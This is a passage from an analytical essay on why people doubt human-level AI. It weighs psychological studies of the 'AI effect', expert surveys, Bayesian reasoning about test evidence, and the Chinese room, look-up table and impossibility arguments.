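Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but in one sense they do believe in human uniqueness, as does anyone who thinks that AGI is impossible. Their belief is the conclusion of an argument. It would explain their doubt only if they had held it before they found the argument, and no one can tell from the belief alone whether they did. If "belief in human uniqueness" just means thinking that machines cannot do what people do, it is the same as the doubt and cannot explain it.

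Proponents of the charge also offer competing explanations for doubt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list three besides exceptionalism. In Johnson's account of the *Nature* essay, the excessive demands for perfect reliability, instant learning and revolutionary discoveries often come from industry leaders, who set their standards by what would be profitable. Turing's induction is another possible explanation. A person who has used several disappointing chatbots may expect the next one to disappoint too, without holding any view about the place of humans in nature.

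Belief in human uniqueness does not clearly predict doubt about human-level AI. Pothos and Widdows trace a long Western tradition of treating words and reason as what makes humans special. From the third century to the nineteenth, students of logic learned a diagram called the tree of Porphyry, which classified humans as the rational animals. When a machine converses fluently, someone raised in that tradition can either declare it intelligent or decide that skill with words was never enough. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn about people who make the first choice too readily, which they call the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after a film character whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

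The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin adds little to the explanation, because people whose pride is wounded can also have a reasonable objection. Humans resisted losing a special place on those two occasions and were wrong, and the comparison implies that this is a third. But Copernicus's opponents also had observational grounds for doubt, since nobody had yet detected the yearly shift in the stars that a moving earth implies. Turing, who used the same episode against the theologians, conceded that their argument seems futile with present knowledge but had "made a quite different impression" before that knowledge was available.

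Why people doubt that AI will reach human level is a factual question, and psychologists can study it with experiments on people's attitudes. Stories about Copernicus, or a critic's impression of an opponent's mood, are weak evidence about it.

### What follows from a motive

Even if the third premise is true of a particular doubter, who rejects AGI because the idea offends a belief that humans are special, the fourth step doesn't follow. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists judged the idea by what it predicted about benzene. An anonymous commenter on Daily Nous made a related complaint about the *Nature* essay's talk of confusions and anthropocentric biases, saying that a compelling enough argument wouldn't need such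 remarks about the people on the other side.

Whether a claim is empirical depends on what it makes more or less likely, not on why someone makes it. A chess lover in 1990 might have insisted, purely out of pride in the human mind, that no machine would ever beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue would still have proved the claim false by beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. Conversely, someone with no special regard for humanity might hold the "only behaviour" doubt, which no test of behaviour can count against.

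Even a belief in human uniqueness can be empirical if it specifies the unique quality. People have often believed that only humans can make tools or innovate. Pothos and Widdows describe chimpanzees that improve a tool in several stages before using it to fish for termites, and New Caledonian crows that make hooked tools to catch insects. They also report that many philosophers and scientists thought abstract reasoning was impossible without language, until recent brain imaging studies found that the two can occur separately. Evidence refuted or weakened each of these beliefs. Evidence could also test the claim that only humans can make scientific discoveries. It couldn't test the claim that only humans have an immaterial intellect unless defenders of that claim specified what a being without one would be unable to do.

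Motives do affect how much weight someone's opinion deserves. If a person would deny that AGI had arrived whatever machines could do, the denial is equally probable whether or not AGI has arrived. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and other people learn nothing about AI from it. That is a good reason to discount the person's opinion, but not their arguments, which others can check. The same applies to anyone who would announce AGI regardless of the evidence.

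Chen and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on guessing at motives. They say that when doubters revise their hypotheses after every new success, so that they always predict failure just beyond what machines can already do, this amounts to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". To support that accusation, a critic needs a record of what particular doubters predicted and how they responded when machines succeeded. A critic can also ask, as Turing did, which test a doubter would accept. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig allow that an insufficient test should be amended, so a doubter may reasonably reject a bad one. But a doubter who cannot name a possible result on any test that would count in a machine's favour has conceded that the doubt is not about anything a test could show.

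## What studies show about why people doubt

To test the charge that doubters are defending human uniqueness, researchers would have to measure belief in uniqueness and doubt about machines separately, then check whether the belief causes the doubt. Psychologists have run experiments on how the public reacts to AI, and other researchers have surveyed experts about what they expect, but hardly anyone has measured both the belief and the doubt in the same people.

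### The "AI effect"

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they noticed that people who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that people change their criteria for what it means to be human when their sense of being special is threatened.

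Santoro and Monin asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were on 20 human attributes. Ten are shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten are distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, though the gap was small for the shared attributes. One shared attribute was "doing computations", which pocket calculators have done better than people for decades, so at least some of these ratings overstated human ability relative to AI.

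In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them about advances in AI and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect" and found it again in later experiments, with 5,111 participants across all five studies. They examined two other explanations, that participants were simply thinking of a nonhuman thing in human terms or were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning AI advances was enough to produce the effect.

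Santoro and Monin expected people who read about AI to see the attributes humans share with it as less essential. Instead, participants thought logic and language as essential as before, and gave more weight to love and morality. This matters for the charge that doubters move the goalposts, because such doubters are supposed to decide that logic or language never mattered once a machine has mastered it.

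The experiments also did not measure what people expect machines to be able to do. A person can consistently believe that love is essential to being human and that a machine will perform almost every cognitive task by next year. The "AI effect" is evidence for one step in the argument about uniqueness, that news about AI makes people value what sets them apart, but not for the next step, that valuing those traits makes people doubt AGI.

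In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin also note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. People don't always respond to humanlike machines by raising their opinion of humans. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attributed a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional abilities, and then judged real employees to be less human, closer to the machines. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, people instead saw a sharper contrast between humans and machines.

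### Art with an AI label

A second group of experiments comes closer to supporting the charge. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 participants, varying only who people believed had made a work of art. People liked the same work less, and thought it less creative, when it was labeled as made by AI. Because the work was the same, the label must have caused the difference. The difference was larger among people who believed more strongly that creativity is uniquely human.

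But Millet and colleagues assigned the labels at random and could not assign the beliefs. Someone who has seen many dull AI pictures may have concluded that machines are not creative. That experience would explain both the person's reported strong belief in human creativity and their low expectations of the next AI picture.

People also infer from a label how a work was made. In *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, Magni, Park and Chao (2023) ran four experiments with 2,039 participants, who sometimes rated a product as less creative when they thought an AI had made it. They consistently believed that the AI had put in less effort, and this accounted for the lower ratings. Someone who values effort might also rate a painting lower if a human artist made it in a minute, so the lower ratings for AI need not reflect a belief that humans are unique.

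Even if pride explained the whole penalty, it would be a value judgement, not a forecast. People who like a picture until they learn that a machine made it are not doubting what the machine can produce. They could expect AI to paint as well as any human and still not want its paintings.

### Beliefs about machine minds

Some studies examine whether people think a machine could have a mind. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study in which Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a "digital human" and told them it had "the exact same capacities to experience suffering, pleasure" and other feelings as a biological human. Participants still credited it with only about half as much sentience. This resembles the stubbornness that critics attribute to doubters, but participants may simply have found the description hard to believe. The study also asked about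 feeling, which many people separate from intelligence.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in May 2024 surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 American adults. They asked whether an AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience, meaning without there being "something it is like" to be that system. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most of the researchers thought so.

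A belief about minds can lead to a prediction about performance. Someone who believes that no machine can have experiences, and that writing a complex book as well as a human requires experiences, must expect that no machine will write one that well. If a machine does, that person can give up the belief about books and keep the one about experiences, much as the Newtonian in Lakatos's example keeps the core of Newton's theory.

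The survey also gives little support to the idea that most people regard the matter as closed. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%, a statistically significant difference. Dreksler and colleagues also examined religiosity as a possible predictor of people's answers, but only in exploratory analyses that they do not discuss in the main paper.

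### The reasons experts give

The survey that doubters cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer on, and only a little over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, so the 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 responses.

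This is the "wrong method" doubt, one of the five. Someone who believes in human uniqueness would also tick "very unlikely", so the answers on reasoning are better evidence of why respondents doubt. Of those who answered these questions, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which are based on explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of what a system needs to reason at a human level. 88.6% called it valuable or essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning, which people would probably not recommend if they were sure that no machine could ever reason like a human.

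The Decoder, a technology news site, lists weaknesses behind the pessimism, including current systems' difficulty with long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world. These are claims about performance, and later systems can refute them one at a time. A preference for symbolic methods might be less disinterested, because a researcher who has spent a career on them has a reason to hope that they turn out to be necessary. That motive is pride in a research programme rather than in the human species.

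Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning a similar question. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". Field set a high bar, defining AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40, people in industry 2.29 and AI safety researchers 3.57. The large gap between safety researchers and the other groups is based on at most ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to go into safety research.

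Field's questionnaire had nine statements, based on the main objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. The statements did not include the claim that humans have something machines must lack. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because the interviews were about the dangers of AI and the experts may have had no reason to mention human uniqueness.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts disagree about when AGI will come because they disagree about specific empirical and conceptual questions. The central question is whether adding computing power and data will keep improving models as regularly as it has so far, and whether the resulting abilities will be enough for general intelligence. Some doubters suspect that present systems cannot even invent the designs that would succeed. Anyone can test that suspicion by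 watching what AI systems contribute to AI research.

These are the reasons experts give, and people do not always know or admit their real motives. An expert who dislikes the idea of a thinking machine is unlikely to say so in a survey when they can give a true technical reason, such as "continual learning is unsolved." So the surveys cannot rule out that such motives drive researchers' doubts, and the experiments cannot establish that they do, because their participants were members of the public. Dreksler and colleagues found that the two groups differ widely on this kind of belief, so inferring one group's motives from the other's is risky. The surveys are also getting old. AAAI and Field collected their answers before OpenAI released GPT-5, and doubts based on what systems cannot do should have weakened in people who have since seen systems do it.

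### Motives among believers

If pride can make people doubt human-level AI, then hope, money or a taste for the marvellous can make people believe in it. No study in this literature measures such motives in people who expect AGI soon. The nearest evidence concerns trust in AI predictions about oneself, which is very different from forecasting AGI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 participants predictions about their own behaviour and told them the predictions came from AI, astrology or a personality test. People with stronger paranormal beliefs, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI, found the AI predictions more valid and more useful. This suggests that some trust in AI has little to do with how well it has performed.

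Field's data show that experts' wishes and beliefs about AI tend to go together. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 out of 5. Those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. The wish could produce the belief, or people could want AGI sooner because they sincerely think AI is easy to control.

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That is sensible, though a stake doesn't always produce the expected belief. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were no more likely than academics to agree that existing methods can produce AGI.

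### A study that could settle it

A better study would apply the same procedure to AI researchers who doubt that AGI is near and to those who expect it soon. It would first measure possible motives: belief in human uniqueness, religiosity, commitment to a rival method, financial interest, and hope that AGI will cure diseases or end drudgery. The questions about uniqueness would have to concern something other than what machines can do, such as whether humans have souls, because otherwise they would measure the doubt itself.

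Participants would then explain their views in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues showed that this is practical on a large scale by sorting 3,718 written answers about what worries AI researchers into 51 categories. Each participant would then name a test they consider fair and say how likely a given result is if their view is right and if it is wrong. After the result came in, they would state their confidence again.

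Bayes' theorem then provides a standard that comes from the participants themselves. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that present methods will not produce AGI by 2035. She gives a certain result a 10% chance if she is right and a 40% chance if she is wrong, and the result occurs. By her own numbers, her confidence should drop to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.5

If she reports 75%, she has moved 25 points less than she said she would. This proves little in a single case, since she may have found a real flaw in the test. With several hundred people and several tests, researchers could compare the shortfall with the motives measured at the start.

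A correlation would not show whether the motive causes the shortfall. A method used in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) might help. Participants watched a video in which an expert argued either that robots can have conscious minds or that they cannot, using arguments from the philosophical debate over whether the mind is purely physical. They then wrote down why the argument was probably true, which makes it more persuasive. If such a video changed researchers' beliefs about the mind, and their forecasts or responses to test results changed too, that would show that the belief influences them. If their beliefs changed but their forecasts did not, that would suggest the belief had little to do with their doubt.

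If the charge is right, doubters who believe strongly in human uniqueness should fall further short of the change in view that their own numbers imply than other doubters do. The same comparison would show whether believers who have invested money in AGI, or who hope for it, change their views too little when a machine fails a test they had expected it to pass.

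## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough

People who hold the "only behaviour" doubt accept everything a machine does but still deny that it is intelligent. Some argue that no computer program could ever be enough for understanding. Others say that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, which researchers can investigate.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this doubt. He was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story. Searle called their view "strong AI", to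 distinguish it from "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes, and he follows the rules to work out which characters to pass back. He does not know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that he is passing back answers. After a while the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English and answers those just as well, but he understands only the English stories.

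A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so he concludes that the computer does not understand Chinese either. His wider argument has two premises:

1. Certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. Searle calls this an empirical fact.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality. The story of the room is meant to establish this.

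It follows that the brain does not produce understanding just by running a program. It also follows that writing the right program would not be enough to build a machine that understands, because the machine would need the same causal powers as a brain. Searle says that only machines can think, but he counts brains as machines and does not limit thinking to humans.

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

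This reply assumes that if the man's calculations produced any understanding, he would have it himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that challenges this assumption. Suppose that each neuron in an English speaker's brain were conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce an understanding of English, and they would be wrong. The man in the room could be making the same mistake. Cole's example shows that the man's lack of understanding is weak evidence about the room as a whole, though it does not show that the room understands Chinese.

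No performance by a machine can help to decide between Searle's view and strong AI, because Searle assumes in his Chinese room example that the answers are perfect. A perfect performance is equally likely on both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

For the same reason, a machine's mistakes are no evidence for Searle's claim. If a chatbot invents a court case, that is a sign of a faulty program, but Searle's claim covers faultless programs too. People who cite the Chinese room and then list the blunders of LLMs are making two separate arguments, and better models could refute only the one about blunders. Searle's argument is also compatible with the arrival of AGI, because he would deny only that the system understood what it was doing.

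### The look-up table

Ned Block, another American philosopher, imagined a different machine. Its programmers have written down and stored every sensible conversation that two people could have in an hour of typing. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it would converse as sensibly as a person, just by looking things up. The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and Block published the first thorough analysis in 1981.

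In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This implies that two systems could be alike in everything they do, and everything they would have done if people had asked them something else, even though only one of them is intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, regardless of its internal processes. The machine's behaviour does differ in some ways from an intelligent speaker's. For example, a table of one-hour conversations has no entry for the sixty-first minute. But Block could imagine a table that covers two hours or a lifetime, so anyone who makes this argument has to name a difference that would remain however large the table was.

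No one could build such a table. Suppose the judge types only 40 messages in the hour and has only 1,000 sensible choices each time. The table would have to cover 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, sequences of messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who uses Block's example on Daily Nous, says the table's size doesn't matter. The example is meant to show that intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, and it can show this even if no one could build the machine.

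Maudlin is right about what the look-up table example proves, but the table's size matters to how strong the evidence is. A judge who has had an hour of sensible conversation can be sure that it did not come from a look-up table, because a table that large could not exist. The judge only has to consider how likely each unintelligent system that could really exist would be to do as well. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That would follow only if we already knew that LLMs were unintelligent, which is in dispute.

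Block's doubt is more open to evidence than Searle's. Searle argues that no set of formal rules would be enough, and he says his point is not that two machines can give the same answers by following different formal rules. Suppose researchers found that an LLM worked through a problem in the same steps as a person. That would give a follower of Block, but not a follower of Searle, a reason to call it intelligent.

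### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues do not need to claim that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of it. It is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which someone who sees paw prints in the snow concludes that a fox has been past. In outline:

1. When people converse sensibly and solve hard problems, the best explanation is that they are intelligent.
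2. Some machines now do these things too.
3. So the best explanation is that these machines are intelligent.

Intelligent behaviour shows that a machine is intelligent only if no rival explanation of the behaviour is much better for machines than it is for people. Paw prints are good evidence of a fox in a wood, but not outside a shop that sells boots with paw-shaped soles, where a customer could have left them.

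In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) claims to have found such a rival explanation. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so when we explain a person's behaviour by their intelligence, no other explanation is available. But engineers built LLMs, and we know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but says that to establish it we would need evidence of behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

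If behaviour counts as intelligent only when its mechanism cannot fully explain it, no computer could qualify. Everything a computer does follows from its program, hardware and inputs, so a complete account of these would explain all its behaviour, however intelligent it was. The condition also makes human intelligence depend on our ignorance of how the brain works. If neuroscientists one day explain every word a person says in terms of neurons, nobody should conclude that the person was never intelligent.

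A mechanism is a rival explanation to intelligence only if it could produce the answers without intelligence, as a crib sheet can. Knowing that an LLM predicts the next word does not tell us whether it works that way. Vannacci argues in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, that a system is complex but not mysterious if we know its design and what its makers trained it to do. But training might have produced a store of remembered phrases or a general method for solving problems, and since either could help to predict text, knowing the goal of the training does not tell us which it produced.

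### How a system was made

Maudlin has a better reason for treating machines differently. On his account, we get our notion of intelligence from what we ourselves do in certain cases. We attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think that they do something similar, and producing the same answers isn't enough. Knowing that a speaker is a human with a normal brain who isn't secretly consulting a phone is therefore relevant, and so is knowing that an AI system did not grow up or go to school.

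Maudlin compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit was grown. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough. But a shopper who learned that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that some might be on the shelf, would be right to stop relying on a quick look. Maudlin does not require a body made of carbon, and he would find the inference to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

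As with the model tuned to an exam, a pass means less when an unintelligent system could have managed it, and how much less depends on how new the task is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner gives a 20% chance that a certain system is intelligent, and that an intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If an unintelligent system would pass only 1% of the time, then after a pass the probability that the system is intelligent is

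(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.18 ÷ 0.188 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose the system has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many questions like those in the test, with good answers. An unintelligent system trained in this way might pass 50% of the time. Replacing 0.01 with 0.5 makes the probability that a system that passes is intelligent 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.31.

Finally, suppose the examiner gives the trained system a task unlike anything in its training text, and an unintelligent system would pass it only 2% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the system is intelligent to about 92%.

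| What the examiner tests | Chance that an unintelligent system passes | Probability of intelligence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that has not learned from human text | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| A system trained on human text, on a familiar kind of task | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| The same trained system, on a task absent from the text | 2% | 92% | 2% |

A pass on a familiar task raises the probability from 20% to 31%, so the examiner can't dismiss it, but a pass on a new task is much stronger evidence.

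This turns part of the dispute into a question about new tasks. Two people who disagree about whether an unintelligent LLM could pass a law exam can look for a task that both would expect such an LLM to fail. If they agree that it would have a 2% chance of passing, even someone who starts out only 1% confident that the system is intelligent should be about 31% confident after one pass, and about 95% confident after a second pass on an independent task.

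The hard part is agreeing on whether a task is new. A puzzle with new wording can still be of a kind that appears thousands of times in the training text, and outsiders often don't know what that text contained. It helps to estimate how well a system could do with only memory and shallow patterns, because the calculation depends on that score. Testers can lower the score by writing the rules of a game after the model's training has ended, or by inventing a small language and asking for translations.

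Another commenter, krell_154, asked Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from a human could ever perform well enough for him to call it intelligent on that basis alone. Maudlin said no, citing the look-up table. His argument does not support so strong an answer. The look-up table shows that behaviour can never make intelligence logically certain, but Maudlin himself describes the inference as one from evidence, and evidence can be strong without being conclusive. For no performance to count as evidence, an unintelligent system would have to be just as likely as an intelligent one to succeed at every task, or the examiner would have to start by giving intelligence a probability of zero, and an impossibly large table is no reason to accept either condition.

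### Whether a different process means a lesser ability

Some doubters say that research has already shown that LLMs arrive at their answers in the wrong way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort new pictures, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not imply that the birds could think abstractly or reason flexibly outside the task.

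The pigeons are a good warning against inferring a broad ability from success at a narrow task. However, finding out whether pigeons can reason flexibly outside that task requires giving them other tasks. The example supports wider testing, but does not settle whether a system that succeeded on all the wider tests could still lack intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues take their main evidence about LLMs from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) studied how people and models judge whether a news outlet is reliable. They first gave six models text from the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets. NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by fixed criteria, had classed 1,188 of these as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones, and two models,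 GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, wrongly classed about a third of them as unreliable.

Loru and colleagues then removed the homepage text and gave the models only each outlet's web address. Performance fell surprisingly little. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with missed cases and false alarms, dropped from 0.86 to 0.78 for Google's Gemini model and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. The models seem to have relied largely on what they had learned about the outlets in training.

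In another experiment, at a laboratory in Rome, 50 people without training in fact-checking chose and ranked five of six criteria for judging a news site. Each participant then browsed six of 37 Italian outlets, reading up to two articles on each. They rated each outlet on their chosen criteria and judged it reliable or not. A group of AI agents running on Gemini followed the same steps for the 27 outlets whose pages they could download.

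The participants' answers were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's ratings. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but had trouble with the reliable ones, and they rejected 77% of the outlets the participants had accepted. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, whereas the participants often placed it last and gave more weight to emotive language and professional writing.

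The experiment found a difference in process, but it doesn't show that the models' process is worse. Professional fact-checkers care about who owns an outlet, so on that criterion the agents were closer to the experts than the participants were. The agents may not have been better judges overall, since anyone who called every outlet unreliable would also catch all the unreliable ones. Loru and colleagues also tested models that are now out of date, and they inferred the models' process from the criteria the models ranked and the keywords the models gave as reasons, without examining what happened inside them.

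Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the experiment differently, writing that the models often matched the human evaluators' final classifications. They add that when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models answered confidently. But the models often matched NewsGuard's experts, not the laboratory participants, who disagreed with the agents about most of the outlets they trusted. The study's main text reports no confidence ratings for the verdicts and no withheld judgements. Both the people and the models had to choose between two answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing who hesitates when they should.

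Loru and colleagues coin the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when an answer's plausibility replaces checking. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop the wider claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival* summarises it as a contrast between people, who attend to reasons, stakes and responsibility, and models, which optimise for plausible language. A Scientific American article about the research lists steps that a person takes in judging a headline, such as drawing on expectations about the source, and says that LLMs cannot carry them out. Yet the web-address result suggests that the models were using something very like an expectation about the source.

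Relying on reputation is a reasonable shortcut for a person or a machine, but it fails when the reputation is undeserved. An experimenter could test whether a judge relies on it by swapping the outlet names on articles from a careful outlet and a disreputable one. A judge who reads the articles should notice the switch, unlike one who goes by the name. If models failed this test more often than people did, their different way of judging would also be a less capable one.

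Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical studies that come closer to showing this. Models in these studies stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, but became unstable after small changes to the test. If a model can answer without the information the question depends on, its score must come partly from something else. This is good evidence about process, and the researchers obtained it entirely by changing the task and observing behaviour.

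The same test applies to the claim that models only recombine what they have read. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make this claim about the open mathematical problems that LLMs had solved by early 2026, and AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, so the claim distinguishes machines from people only if its proponents can name a problem that people could solve but recombination could not.

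### Performance and competence

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which anthropocentric bias can distort such comparisons. They draw on the linguistic distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the bias of treating a model's failure at a task as proof that it lacks the underlying competence, while overlooking other possible causes. For example, a model that answers incorrectly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical may still assign the grammatical one a higher probability. The model then has some grammatical competence that the form of the question hides.

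The other bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model used a different method from people. A bookkeeper who learned to multiply on an abacus and one who learned on paper follow different steps, but both can multiply. A child who has memorised the times tables up to twelve can answer 7 × 8 but not 17 × 23. The child's method is a reason to deny that the child can multiply in general, but only because it works for so few numbers. A doubter who objects to a model's method should likewise be able to say where that method will stop working.

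This puts a burden on the doubter, but the distinction can also protect the believer. If every failure can be blamed on the form of the question, no failure will count against the model. To avoid this, the believer has to name the obstacle, remove it, and give up the excuse if the score doesn't rise. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup preserved its reasoning, which suggests that the standard setup had hidden much of its ability.

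### How far evidence can reach

Evidence can bear on the "only behaviour" doubt when the doubter's reason has observable consequences. Someone who suspects that a model is repeating its training text should become less suspicious if it succeeds on new tasks and more suspicious if it fails. Someone who follows Block may also want to know how the model produces its answers. Researchers can look inside a network to see whether it has stored separate answers or learned one procedure that produces them all, then change part of the procedure to check whether the answers change as expected.

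Maudlin's version is harder to settle. He wants reason to believe that a machine does something appropriately similar to what we do, but he admits that we don't understand how we do it. Anyone comparing the two processes therefore lacks much of the necessary information about ours. Neuroscience could supply some of it, but people would still have to decide how similar is similar enough. That decision is partly about what "intelligence" means, so evidence about brains and machines can inform it but can't settle it alone.

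Evidence about a machine's behaviour or program cannot count for or against Searle's doubt. He allows that a machine with the brain's causal powers would understand, but he gives no way of telling which machines have them, since by his own account a machine without them could give identical answers. Philosophical arguments could still defeat his position, for example by showing that the man in the room doesn't fairly represent the whole system, or that a program could be enough for understanding. But no test score could do so. Searle's doubt also gives no reason to expect that any task will remain beyond machines, so it matters to somebody asking whether a machine understands what it is doing, but not to somebody asking only which jobs AI will be able to do.

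## Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

Some doubters think mathematics prevents machines from having certain human abilities, however good the engineering becomes. Searle's argument, by contrast, is compatible with machines doing every task that humans can.

Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically impossible differ in strength. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts them using terms from computer science. The strongest claim is that human-level performance is uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it. A weaker claim is that it is intractable, meaning that any program that produced it would take impossibly long to run. A doubter can also accept that a good, fast program exists and claim only that nobody could find it by training on a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical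 arguments about language models are really claims about learning, even when they sound stronger.

### From complex systems to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith have defended the impossibility of AGI in two editions of a book, and their essay of October 2026 answers the main replies to it. Their version of materialism, which they call "nomological monism", holds that the mind is entirely physical but that nobody can capture it in mathematics. Humans are not special in this respect, because the same is supposed to hold for all organisms and all of inanimate nature. In outline, the argument is:

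1. A complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, produces human intelligence. (Empirical.)
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so records of their past are a poor guide to their future. (The definition of "non-ergodic" is mathematical, but whether a given system fits it is empirical.)
3. Machine learning guarantees results only when future data resemble the training data. (Mathematical.)
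4. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence by training, and nobody can write one down as equations either. (A forecast about what mathematicians and engineers will manage, so empirical.)
5. Without an adequate model of a system, no computer can reproduce its behaviour. (Partly a matter of what "model" and "reproduce" mean.)
6. So no machine will ever be an AGI.

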